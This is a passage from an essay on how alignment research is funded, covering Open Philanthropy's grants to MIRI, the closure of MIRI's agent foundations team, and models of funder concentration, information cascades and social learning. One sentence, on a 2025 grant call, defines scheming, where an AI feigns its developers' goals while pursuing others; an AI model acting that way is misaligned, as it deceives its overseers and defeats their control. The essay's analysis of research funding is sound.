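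The staff also explained why they were funding research they doubted. Few people were clearly qualified to assess it, and traditional funders were unlikely to support it. MIRI's unusual pessimism about standard safety methods added variety to the field. Part of the money was in recognition of MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, and part was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

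### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence for the grant was a very positive outside review of MIRI's work on logical induction.

The paper "Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. MIRI's researchers found an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is far too slow for practical use.

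Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom both the field and one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered outstanding. It had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. On balance, its technical advisers' opinions still left it skeptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

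The increase of $750,000 a year was more than a third of MIRI's 2016 budget. If ten funders had each supplied a tenth of this money and consulted their own reviewers, one enthusiastic reviewer might have moved only $75,000. Concentrated funding can therefore magnify a favorable judgement as well as a negative one. The reviewer was only part of the reason for the increase. Open Philanthropy had also made several other safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

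A funder that hopes for a few very large successes can reasonably listen to one enthusiast, because average opinion predicts such successes poorly. But a funder that consults enough experts will eventually find a supporter for almost any approach.

A few months before the larger grant, Dewey argued that MIRI was already about the right size. Dewey estimated a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place. After taking the alternatives into account, Dewey lowered the estimate to 10%.

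One reason for the low estimate was that Dewey knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone design or repair it. Another was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. Dewey recognized that this lack of advocates could mislead, since few professional philosophers advocated MIRI's decision theory either, even though Dewey thought the theory was very good philosophy.

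Even at 10%, Dewey wanted to fund enough research to keep testing whether it applied to advanced AI and to give other researchers a chance to encounter it. Such funding guards against wrongly rejecting an approach, because evidence in its favor can appear only if someone keeps working on it.

Dewey preferred training AI to reason in ways people approve of, an alternative that came largely from Christiano's writing. One commenter suspected that it looked more promising only because fewer people had scrutinized it. Christiano replied that the approach was easier to criticize because it was concrete, and that MIRI's would run into many of the same problems.

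### More money and less hope

Open Philanthropy's support kept growing despite its doubts.

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years, on top of the 2017 grant | $1.3 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million, mainly for 2020 and 2021 | $3.9 million |

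Open Philanthropy based the size of its 2019 grant to MIRI on a committee's combined judgements, so the amount depended less on any one reviewer. According to Longterm Wiki, the 2020 grant included $1.46 million from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. The wiki estimates that Open Philanthropy was then covering about 60% of MIRI's expected budgets.

MIRI wrote in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that further growth depended on finding enough other money to keep Open Philanthropy's share to half or less. By 2020 that share was about two thirds of the year's contributions. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and everyone else gave about $1.1 million, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020).

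These grants supported MIRI as a whole, and agent foundations was only part of its work. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI's main effort went into new, engineering-heavy research that it mostly kept private. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. That statement applied only to the newer project and not to agent foundations, which MIRI ran separately and continued.

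In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) noted that it had kept its agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 and had not tried to expand it. It was not short of money, since its revenue rose to $25.6 million in 2021, partly because of a large cryptocurrency donation. In a later update, MIRI (2024) reported that it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019.

In its strategy update, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because its leaders now thought alignment research would probably not succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough because AI was progressing so rapidly. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or letting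 it continue as an independent group under MIRI's legal sponsorship, but decided against both.

One member of the team, Abram Demski, still had no grant more than a month later and asked readers for monthly donations. Discussions about the team's future, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of Demski's research time that year. Yet Demski (2024) reports in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised continuing with roughly the same research.

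### What the grant calls left out

By then Open Philanthropy's public calls offered little to people who wanted to do this kind of work elsewhere. In the 2021 call, Beckstead and Bergal invited projects on deep learning systems, focusing on futures in which developers build advanced AI from large neural networks. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years. The four areas were measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million for the resulting projects, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022).

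When Open Philanthropy's staff posted a draft of the call for comment, one reader suspected that much useful, underfunded research applied equally well to other kinds of AI, and asked whether a call for that research would follow. Open Philanthropy replied that it was open to suggestions and that the call was an experiment. Open Philanthropy could also fund broader projects within the four areas, but would judge them by how well they addressed the problems of deep learning. Objections to the scope had little chance of changing it, because the staff had already said they were unlikely to add or remove areas.

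The 2025 call set a high bar for two areas where agent foundations might have fitted: conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. In the second, applicants had to explain how their approach would avoid or reduce scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The staff kept the bar high even though they accepted that the approaches under discussion might all be inadequate for superintelligence, which is close to MIRI's argument for new theory.

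Open Philanthropy did invite theoretical work on inductive biases, the tendencies that make a trained network generalize one way rather than another. Mathematicians could therefore still apply on ordinary terms if they studied the kind of system AI companies were building.

### Why the work shrank

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI rose during the first four years after the 2016 review, and the agent foundations team lasted for eight, so the verdict did not simply cut off the research's funding. It could still have discouraged academics or donors outside MIRI who read that experts were unimpressed, but there is no count of such people.

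The immediate cause was the judgement of MIRI's own leaders. The team could stay at MIRI only as long as Soares and Yudkowsky believed in it, a form of concentration that would not show up in a count of funders. An organization with several independent research leads might have kept the team, but might also have spent many more years on research that had no realistic chance of finishing in time.

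The rise of large language models prompted their judgement. The advisers' 2016 objection depended on deep learning leading to transformative AI within 20 years, and progress since then has made that look much more likely. But MIRI's leaders gave a different reason for giving up. They stressed that the theory would not arrive soon enough, whereas the advisers had doubted that it would apply to deep learning systems at all. More funding in 2016 might have been useful if time was the only problem, but extra years would not have helped much if the advisers were right.

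The lack of results supports both explanations. Dewey had said he was most likely to become more optimistic from seeing a complete mathematical description help with a real AI system. MIRI's strategy updates of 2020 and 2024 mention no such success. In the 2024 update, MIRI conceded that the whole field, including its own researchers, had made little progress compared with what safety required.

A commenter on that update thought MIRI was giving up too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them had similar assumptions. If so, their failures would be weak evidence of what people with different ideas could achieve.

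MIRI's leaders had good reason to want the research to succeed, which makes their pessimism more convincing. But their pessimism does not fully confirm the 2016 verdict, because Open Philanthropy thought other research directions were more promising, while MIRI remained pessimistic about most of those too.

### Who pays for theory now

Some of the work moved to another employer. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported in a mid-year update that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel as MIRI moved away from mathematical safety research. Appel had worked with Vanessa Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses it is considering. In 2020, MIRI had named infra-Bayesianism as one of its two most interesting pieces of public work.

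The largest new funding sources for alignment theory are British public programs. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program aims for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has invited work in learning theory, game theory and computational complexity. Its first round is worth more than Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 combined.

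Agent foundations has probably benefited much less from the two new programs than alignment theory as a whole has. A proof about how neural networks learn may use the same mathematics as a theory of idealized agents but answer a different question. Agent foundations researchers can apply if they connect their work to the programs' aims, but the programs' total budgets don't show how many have done so.

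### How the case differs from SAEs

The people who judged SAEs had built them and could point to tasks on which a simpler method did better. To judge agent foundations, Open Philanthropy relied on people who mostly worked on other approaches. They had less reason to defend it but also less experience of it, and their main objection was a forecast about what future AI would be like. MIRI's decision in 2024, when insiders gave up on research they had once championed, is therefore a better comparison with Google DeepMind's change of direction.

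SAE researchers also had more places to go, including Anthropic and university groups. In agent foundations, when one team lost its institutional home, experienced researchers had to look for grants. Many individual donors had given money to MIRI, but they supported the organization and could not easily keep the team together after the team left.

The verdicts differ most in how hard they are to check. Korznikov and colleagues could test SAEs on open models without outside funding, and anyone who doubts their results can do the same. Mathematical work needs even less equipment, but fewer people are qualified to do it. The outside reviewer of MIRI's paper on self-reasoning programs guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and that one of them could finish it in well under a year. Even a successful proof would not show that the theory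 applied to advanced AI. If the 2016 verdict was a false rejection, an outsider would have had great difficulty proving it.

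## Models of how many funders can say yes

The chance that a good idea is rejected depends partly on how many people could approve it, and how long the mistake lasts depends on whether anyone keeps testing the idea. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of both. Nobody has measured how often alignment funders are wrong, so any error rates in such models are only illustrations.

### One yes or every yes

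*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging decision-makers who all make mistakes. In a polyarchy, any one of them can approve a project, and a project that one rejects can go to another. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. Sah and Stiglitz likened polyarchies, such as market economies, to electrical relays in parallel, and hierarchies, such as bureaucracies, to relays in series.

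Suppose two deciders judge independently, and each approves a given project with probability p. In parallel, the project gets through if the first approves it, or if the first rejects it and the second approves:

p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p)

In series, both deciders must approve, which happens with probability p². The gap between the two results is 2p(1 − p), the probability that the deciders disagree. The systems therefore differ only in what happens to projects with mixed reviews.

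Suppose that each funder wrongly rejects a good alignment proposal 40% of the time. With one funder, 40% of good proposals go unfunded. With three funders who judge independently, a good proposal goes unfunded only when all three wrongly reject it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time.

That result depends heavily on the funders judging independently. Suppose that half the time all three adopt the opinion of one adviser, who is also wrong about 40% of good proposals, and that otherwise they judge for themselves. All three then reject 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 6.4%, or about 23%, of good proposals, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent funders. Adding more funders who consult the same adviser could not bring the figure below 20%, because the adviser's mistakes alone account for that much.

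A newcomer may need approval from both a mentor and a funder, as MATS fellows did for the extension phase in 2024. If each wrongly rejects 40% of good proposals, only 36% get past both, so 64% fail. With three independent funders to try instead of one, the failure rate drops to 44%, but adding more funders could never bring it below 40%, because the mentor would still reject that many. Adding a second mentor would help far more than adding a fourth funder, lowering the failure rate from 44% to 21%.

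Sharing a source has the opposite effect on gates in series, where a proposal must pass both. If the mentor and the single funder follow the same adviser half the time, 52% of good proposals fail instead of 64%, because the two more often wrongly reject the same proposals. Correlated judgement harms good proposals when researchers rely on a second opinion to rescue a rejected idea.

### What the extra approvals cost

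Each additional funder who can say yes also gives bad proposals another chance. If three funders each independently approve 20% of bad proposals, about 49% of bad proposals (1 − 0.8³) will get at least one yes.

Whether that is a price worth paying depends on how many proposals are bad. Suppose that 10 out of 100 are good:

| Who has to approve | Good proposals funded, out of 10 | Bad proposals funded, out of 90 |
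|---|---|---|
| One funder | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Any one of three independent funders | 9.4 | 43.9 |
| Any one of three funders who share a source half the time | 7.7 | 31.0 |
| A mentor and one funder | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| A mentor and any one of three independent funders | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Two members of a committee of three | 6.5 | 9.4 |

Three independent funders together fund 3.4 more good proposals and 26 more bad ones than a single funder does. This is worthwhile only if a good proposal gains nearly eight times as much as a bad one wastes. That may well be true in research, where one success can make up for many failures, but a funder who expects modest results from every grant would do better with fewer approvals.

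The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the three funders make 53 grants and the single funder makes 24. Sah and Stiglitz also considered the case where the number of projects is fixed. Deciders in parallel then have to be stricter, and the better system is the one that approves more good projects. If the three funders raised their standards until they made only 24 grants between them, and reviewers' errors followed a bell curve, the three would have a smaller advantage, funding about 7.2 good proposals compared with the single funder's 6.

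A committee of three that made 24 grants by majority vote would do slightly better still, funding 7.7 good proposals. Even at the original standards, the committee funds more good proposals than a single judge and about half as many bad ones. It has one budget, so it would count as one funder in any measure of concentration. At least in this example, the number of independent judgements matters more than the number of separate budgets. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later worked out the best size for a committee and how much agreement it should require, given that every extra evaluation costs something.

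Funders in parallel have good reason to be strict even without a fixed budget, because nobody will check their approvals and some of the proposals they receive have already failed elsewhere. In the example, the first funder turns down 4 good proposals and 72 bad ones, so only about 5% of the proposals that go to the next funder are good, compared with 10% of the original pool.

When deciders adjust their standards in this way, the effect of a poor pool can reverse. With fixed error rates, parallel approval does relatively worse as the proportion of good projects falls. But in one example where Sah and Stiglitz let everyone choose the best standard, parallel approval did better whenever fewer than half the projects were good. The example limits how wrong a reviewer can be, so deciders could set a standard so high that no bad project ever met it. Parallel approval then only gave good projects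 a second chance. No grantmaker has such a standard, so the result is less encouraging than it seems for a field where most ideas fail.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) presents a more worrying case for requiring agreement. It considers several people who all want the common good and can each take an action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

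The decision depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high even though the average of many estimates tends to be close to the truth. This gets worse as the group grows. If each person has probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for bad proposals that need only one yes. If the action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, one person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, but at least one of four people would do so about half the time.

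One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one person who was optimistic about the outcome to introduce them.

The curse is most serious when an action affects many people and nobody can undo it. Bostrom and colleagues note that reversible actions have a milder version of the problem, because people waste resources taking and then undoing them. Most poor alignment grants probably belong in this milder group, since they use up money and a few researchers' time but everyone else can ignore the results. A project that might also make AI more dangerous, for instance by publishing a technique others could misuse, is closer to the rabbit case. A field could reasonably require several approvals for such projects and only one for ordinary research.

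The argument also works in reverse. If any member of a group can block an action, the lowest estimate of its value determines whether it happens, and good actions happen too rarely. The paper's examples include vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A mentor and a funder each have this power when a newcomer's project needs approval from both. The curse is therefore an argument against lone vetoes as well as lone approvals, and does not favor having few deciders in general.

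Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in these situations make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is to require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In their example, where the true values of possible actions average zero with a standard deviation of 1, each person should require an estimate of about 0.5 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. Another way is to let one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest. This removes the group's bias toward acting but leaves it exposed to that member's mistakes, much as a field with one funder is exposed to that funder's mistakes. A majority vote did better in their comparison, as the committee did in the funding example.

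Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They suggest that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting a strong pressure to conform, which they suspect is now weak in science. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against them.

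Alignment may still have some of that pressure. The strategy meetings Lewars recalls suggest that some organizations look for Coefficient Giving's approval before they apply. If this is common, the field probably has too few funders approving projects on their own, rather than too many.

### From one proposal to a whole approach

A negative verdict usually concerns a whole approach rather than a single proposal, which makes relying on one funder much riskier. Suppose an approach leads to ten good proposals. A funder who judged each one independently, with a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting it, would reject all ten about once in 10,000 cases. A funder who judged the approach once, with the same chance of error, and applied that verdict to every proposal would reject all ten 40% of the time. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant call fell between these two cases, because it set a high bar for some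 topics but an outstanding proposal could still meet it.

Even so, having a single funder does not necessarily make more researchers leave a good approach on average. Suppose 100 researchers work on such an approach, each with a separate, independent funder that has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting it. About 60 of them will keep their funding. If all 100 instead depend on one funder with the same error rate, there is a 40% chance that they all lose their funding and a 60% chance that they all keep it. Compared with independent funders, 60 more researchers lose their funding in the first case and 40 more keep it in the second, so the average amplification is 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 40 = 0.

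The earlier example with three funders had a different result because one funder's yes was enough to fund the whole proposal. Here each funder pays for only one researcher, so concentration makes the outcome more extreme without changing the average. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, similarly found that the quality of appointed managers varies more over time in a more centralized system.

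But the average stays at zero only if researchers can correct both kinds of mistake equally well, and they probably can't.

### Why wrong rejections last

Funders pay for research that may expose their mistake when they wrongly approve an approach, but not when they wrongly reject one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. They showed that people and organizations that repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones.

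Suppose researchers run five follow-up tests on every funded approach, each test is right 70% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is right with probability of about 0.84, so the tests will usually expose a wrong approval. A dropped approach gets no tests, so the probability of correcting a wrong rejection is zero.

Follow-up tests reduce the main disadvantage of having three funders instead of one, which is that they start more bad approaches. Suppose there are 100 approaches, of which 10 are good, and the error rates are the same as in the table. One funder starts 6 good approaches and 18 bad ones, and about 5 good and 3 bad remain after the tests. Three independent funders start 9.4 good approaches and 44 bad ones, and about 8 good and 7 bad remain. The tests remove most of the extra bad approaches that come from having three funders, although someone has to pay to test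 all 44 bad ones. Follow-up tests can't recover the 4 good approaches that the single funder never started.

In practice, people often reduce their effort on an approach without abandoning it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias persists in this case. In one example, many learners each take two noisy measurements of something whose true value is zero. Those who get a positive average take ten more, and the rest take only one more.

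A learner whose first two measurements average +1 ends up, on average, with an estimate of 1/6, because the ten new measurements outweigh the first two. A learner who starts at −1 ends up, on average, at −2/3, because a single new measurement changes the estimate little. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the learners' final estimates average −0.14, and 59% are below zero. The error grows in proportion to the noise, so it should be larger in research with erratic early results.

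The bias arises even though these learners have no prejudice and correctly average everything they have seen. It fades as they collect more evidence, so it matters most for young approaches with few results.

Better statistics would remove only part of the problem. A Bayesian learner starts with a reasonable expectation and gives a small sample little weight. Denrell showed that the beliefs of such learners are correct on average. In a standard case, however, most of them still estimate below the average value of the options they are learning about, and a minority with higher estimates balances them out. Most funders could therefore be somewhat too pessimistic about an approach even if they all reasoned perfectly.

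A rejection can also destroy what people had already learned. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker whose information becomes more precise with each acceptance but returns to a baseline after every rejection. Research teams partly fit this model. Papers survive when a team breaks up, but much of its practical knowledge leaves with its members, and a later funder might have to pay to rebuild it.

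A hundred independent funders would all be subject to the hot stove effect, but they would not all begin with the same bad impression of an approach. Those who began with a good impression would keep paying for tests, and the others could read the results. If each funder wrongly rejects a good approach 40% of the time, the chance that nobody continues funding it is 40% with one funder and 6.4% with three independent funders.

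That protection fails if everyone relies on the field's shared opinion. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective hot stove effect, in which people are more likely to update a group's rating of something when that rating is high. They tested their model in an online experiment and on more than 160 million ratings from sites such as Amazon and Yelp. A restaurant with bad reviews gets few customers who might correct them. Similarly, an approach with a bad reputation may attract few researchers who could improve it.

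Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because people take longer to give up on options that disappoint them. But they are also more likely to persist with options that really are poor. Long grants for unfashionable research have the same drawback.

### A simulation with one funder

The models so far treat each decision separately. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates a whole field over 50 years, with one central funder choosing which scientists to support. The model represents a research topic as a grid on which each square is a possible project and neighboring squares are similar projects. The height of a square is the importance of what the project would discover, and the model places hills on the grid at random.

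Each scientist works on one square for two to seven years, then adds the square's height to the field's total and tries to move to the highest square next to it. Every year, the scientists whose grants have ended compete for funding with newcomers who start on random squares. About one in five candidates gets a grant.

Avin compared five ways for the funder to choose:

- best: the candidates on the highest squares, as if the funder already knew how every project would turn out
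- best visible: the highest candidates among those close to present or past research, as an idealized form of peer review
- lottery: candidates at random
- old boys: the original scientists forever, with no newcomers
- triage: half the grants by peer review among familiar projects and half by lottery among unfamiliar ones

Under peer review, the funder could see no further than two squares from where someone had worked. Avin based this limit partly on a study by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers' scores fell steeply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new.

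In the simplest version of the simulation, a project was worth nothing once someone had completed it, and choosing with perfect knowledge worked best. Avin also made major discoveries reduce the value of similar projects and create a new hill elsewhere. With all of these changes, the lottery and triage did about as well as perfect knowledge on large grids.

The lottery also did much better than peer review on grids of at least 100 by 100 squares. An earlier version of the paper, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, reports that funding based on past results did slightly better than chance on small grids. Scientists soon explore most of a small grid, so the funder can see nearly everything. On a large grid, peer review keeps funding work in familiar areas.

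How far the funder can see therefore matters a great deal. On a grid of 150 by 150 squares, the lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three squares. Triage kept an advantage even when they could see four or five.

Avin also checked whether peer review protects a funder from embarrassing failures. In the simplest version of the model, peer review did more than the lottery to guarantee a minimum value for individual projects. That benefit disappeared once discoveries could change the value of other projects.

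The simulation helps explain how a funder's way of choosing matters, but it shows little about whether a field should have one funder or several, since every run has exactly one. A funder can miss good approaches without ever reaching a negative verdict on them because it has no way of judging unfamiliar ones, a weakness Open Philanthropy admitted for one topic in its 2025 guide.

Several of the model's assumptions favor the lottery. Its newcomers appear at random locations, whereas real newcomers tend to cluster around fashionable topics, so a lottery among them would explore less. All scientists are equally skilled, and every project finds whatever was there, so the lottery never funds incompetent work. Discoveries reduce the value of nearby projects and create new hills that may be far away, which, as Avin acknowledges, implicitly rewards exploration. Scientists do not share their findings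 until a grant ends. Each comparison averages only five runs, and Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealized model.

The comparison omits baseline funding, a small, steady amount of money for every scientist. Sakamoto extended Avin's model to include it in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding*. Baseline funding could support long-term research. It would also address the hot stove effect, because any approach with willing researchers would keep some chance of producing new evidence.

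### Where alignment differs from the models

The assumption that a dropped approach gets no further tests is too pessimistic for research that takes little money. Outsiders could afford to retest SAEs and kept publishing on them after the negative verdict, so a mistaken verdict would have had a fair chance of being corrected.

Other approaches cost more. Training methods that need near-frontier models are far too expensive for most people to fund themselves, and mathematical theory may take years of salary. Even a cheap retest helps only if somebody with money notices and believes it. One test that is right 70% of the time is a weak reason to overturn an established opinion, particularly if the tester is unknown.

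Tests may also be much less reliable than 70%. If each of five tests were right 55% of the time, the majority would be right only 59% of the time, and an approach could survive or fail mostly by luck. This may be true of agent foundations. Approving more approaches would then be less attractive, because follow-up research would miss many of the bad ones.

Parallel approval also assumes that one yes is enough, which is not generally true in alignment because funders differ so much in size. A small fund such as AISTOF could support a modest project that Coefficient Giving had turned down, but not an organization as large as Resolution. An individual researcher may have five or six funders who could say yes, while a large laboratory may have only one or two.

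Finally, the models assume that the supply of proposals doesn't depend on who judges them. Sah and Stiglitz recognized that this is unrealistic, because people have less reason to develop projects for a system that is likely to reject them. Grant calls and mentors' lists can discourage alignment researchers in the same way, and having three independent funders doesn't help if nobody writes the proposal.

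## Models and experiments on following a prominent judge

The example of three funders who share an adviser simply assumed that they follow the same person half the time. Economists have studied why sensible people would follow someone else's judgment. Copying someone better informed is often each person's best choice, even if the group ends up using much less evidence than its members have.

### When the best-informed person goes first

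*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Each has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not why. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is the same whatever their own evidence shows. The next person learns nothing from that choice, so their best choice doesn't depend on their own evidence either.

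One example is a paper that a journal has rejected. A referee at a second journal who hears about this should lean toward rejecting it, and a third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further that way. Only rejections can cascade, because an acceptance ends the process.

Something similar can happen when a researcher takes a grant proposal from one funder to the next. If later funders always copy the first, they will fund none of the good proposals that the first wrongly rejects. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to tell a second doctor the first one's opinion. A funder could likewise avoid asking applicants who else has rejected their proposal.

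If the person with the best evidence decides first, the cascade starts immediately. Suppose an approach is as likely to be good as bad. A research lead's tests are right with probability q, and each follower's tests are right with a lower probability, p. The lead drops the approach, but a follower's own test favors it. For this follower, the odds that the approach is good are:

(1 − q)/q × p/(1 − p)

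The first fraction is the effect of the lead's rejection, and the second is the effect of the follower's favorable test. Whenever p is smaller than q, the product is below 1 and the follower should drop the approach too. If the lead is right 70% of the time and the follower 60%, the odds are about 0.64 to 1, or a 39% chance that the approach is good.

The next follower knows that the previous one would have copied the lead in any case, and so has only the lead's choice and one new test to go on. The same is true of everyone who comes later. However many people join, the group relies on the lead's evidence alone and is wrong 30% of the time, the same as the lead.

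In this model, followers greatly amplify a mistaken verdict. If the lead wrongly rejects a good approach, all 100 followers leave it, though about 60 would have stayed if they had relied on their own tests. But copying the lead also prevents mistakes, so average amplification is slightly negative. Over many good approaches, an average of 70 followers stay when they copy the lead, compared with 60 when they decide for themselves.

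A small advantage in accuracy can give a lead far too much influence. Suppose the lead judges first and is right 61% of the time, while everyone else would be right 60% of the time on their own. Everyone else then copies the lead and is wrong 39% of the time. If the lead is right only 59% of the time, the second person relies on their own evidence, so the third can learn from two people and is wrong about 36% of the time.

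Bikhchandani and colleagues admit that it is often unrealistic for the first person to determine the whole outcome, but they expect that person to have disproportionate influence in a more general model. A well-informed person who decides late can break a cascade, so a group might learn more if its best-informed member went last.

Google DeepMind's team was not the first to decide about SAEs, so a researcher who was deciding in April 2025 had much more information than the team's choice alone.

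### One good judge or several weaker ones

When followers copy a prominent judge, their own evidence goes unused, but that evidence may add little. The table compares ways of reaching a verdict when good and bad approaches are equally common.

| How the group decides | How often it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Everyone copies a lead who is right 70% of the time | 30% |
| Majority of 3 independent judges, each right 60% of the time | 35% |
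| Majority of 5 such judges | 32% |
| Majority of 7 such judges | 29% |
| Majority of 15 such judges | 21% |
| Majority of 15 independent judges, each right 55% of the time | 35% |
| A long line of people, each right 60% of the time, who see only earlier choices | 37% |

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote needs at least seven judges to beat the lead. If each is right only 55% of the time, it needs nearly 30. A field where only a handful of people can test an approach could therefore do better by trusting the best of them.

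The last row shows that cascades can happen even without a leader. In it, equals who decide in turn do worse than people who copy a good lead.

The majority of 15 also requires 15 people to test the approach separately. If their judgements were correlated, the group would be wrong more often than the table shows.

Followers may also overestimate how often the lead is right. If they believe the lead is right 70% of the time but the true figure is 55%, the group will follow the lead and be wrong 45% of the time, while each follower alone would be wrong 40% of the time. This could easily happen in research, where people may earn a reputation for running good experiments and then make forecasts about whole approaches, which is a different skill.

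### What changes when the lead publishes the evidence

In the simplest model, each person's evidence has a fixed strength, so the lead's choice already reveals what the lead found, and publishing data and code would add nothing. But real results range from marginal to overwhelming, and a follower who knows only that the lead left cannot tell how strong the lead's result was. A follower who reads the experiments can give a marginal result little weight.

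Published code also makes it easier for other people to run their own tests. If they publish their results too, their evidence is no longer lost when they copy the lead. If the lead and 14 followers, with the accuracies in the first example, pooled all their results and weighted them correctly, they would be wrong about 20% of the time instead of 30%. The lead's result deserves only about as much weight as two followers' results that agree.

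Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how much occasional public evidence would help 1,000 people who decide in turn. Each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time, and each public result is equally reliable. Without public evidence, 81% of cascades are correct. An average of one public result per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

A cascade can be easy to break because the people who joined it added no evidence. In the example with the research lead, one public result that favors the approach and is as reliable as a follower's own test is not quite enough to change what followers do. After two such results, followers whose own tests were favorable should stay, even if hundreds of people have already left.

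However, publishing early does not always help. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a weak public signal released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first person's choice less informative to others.

The Google DeepMind team published its experiments on SAEs, so Marks could argue that sparse probing was the wrong test. But the people Garriga-Alonso met who said that SAEs don't work were passing on only a conclusion. Anyone who relied on them was in much the same position as the followers in the model.

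### Influence that doesn't shrink as a field grows

Researchers watch each other's choices, but they also talk, often about the same question for months. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, modeled people who start with independent, noisy estimates of some quantity and repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbors' opinions. They proved that everyone's opinion in a large society converges to the truth if and only if the most influential person's influence shrinks toward zero as the society grows.

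Influence here means the weight that a person's first estimate has in the final consensus. A person can have great influence even if nobody defers to them much at any one time. Suppose each researcher gives 10% weight to a prominent lead's opinion in every round of discussion and keeps 90% on their own. The lead gives 10% weight to the average opinion of everyone else. The lead's influence is then:

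0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.5

Half of the final consensus comes from the lead's first estimate, whether there are 20 other researchers or 20,000. If all the first estimates are equally reliable, the formula for the effective number of funders also gives the effective number of opinions. With 600 people, that number is about 4, because the lead's share of one half alone adds 0.25 to the sum of squares.

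The lead could reduce this influence by giving more weight to the others' opinions. At a weight of 40%, the lead's influence would fall to 0.10/0.50, or 0.2, and the effective number of opinions would rise to about 24.

Golub and Jackson also warn that a prominent group can prevent a society from reaching the truth even if no individual in it stands out. In alignment, such a group could include a few research leads, mentors and grantmakers who all talk to one another. They also found that how quickly people reach agreement is unrelated to whether they agree on the truth, so the speed of a consensus against an approach is not evidence of whether the consensus is right.

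The people in the model are naive, because they never notice when they hear the same opinion twice through different friends. Careful researchers sometimes notice this and ask who ran the experiment. The model also leaves out new evidence, which would gradually make anyone's first estimate matter less.

### When everyone hears about an unlucky result

In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in which sharing results widely can do harm. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes the model and tests its limits.

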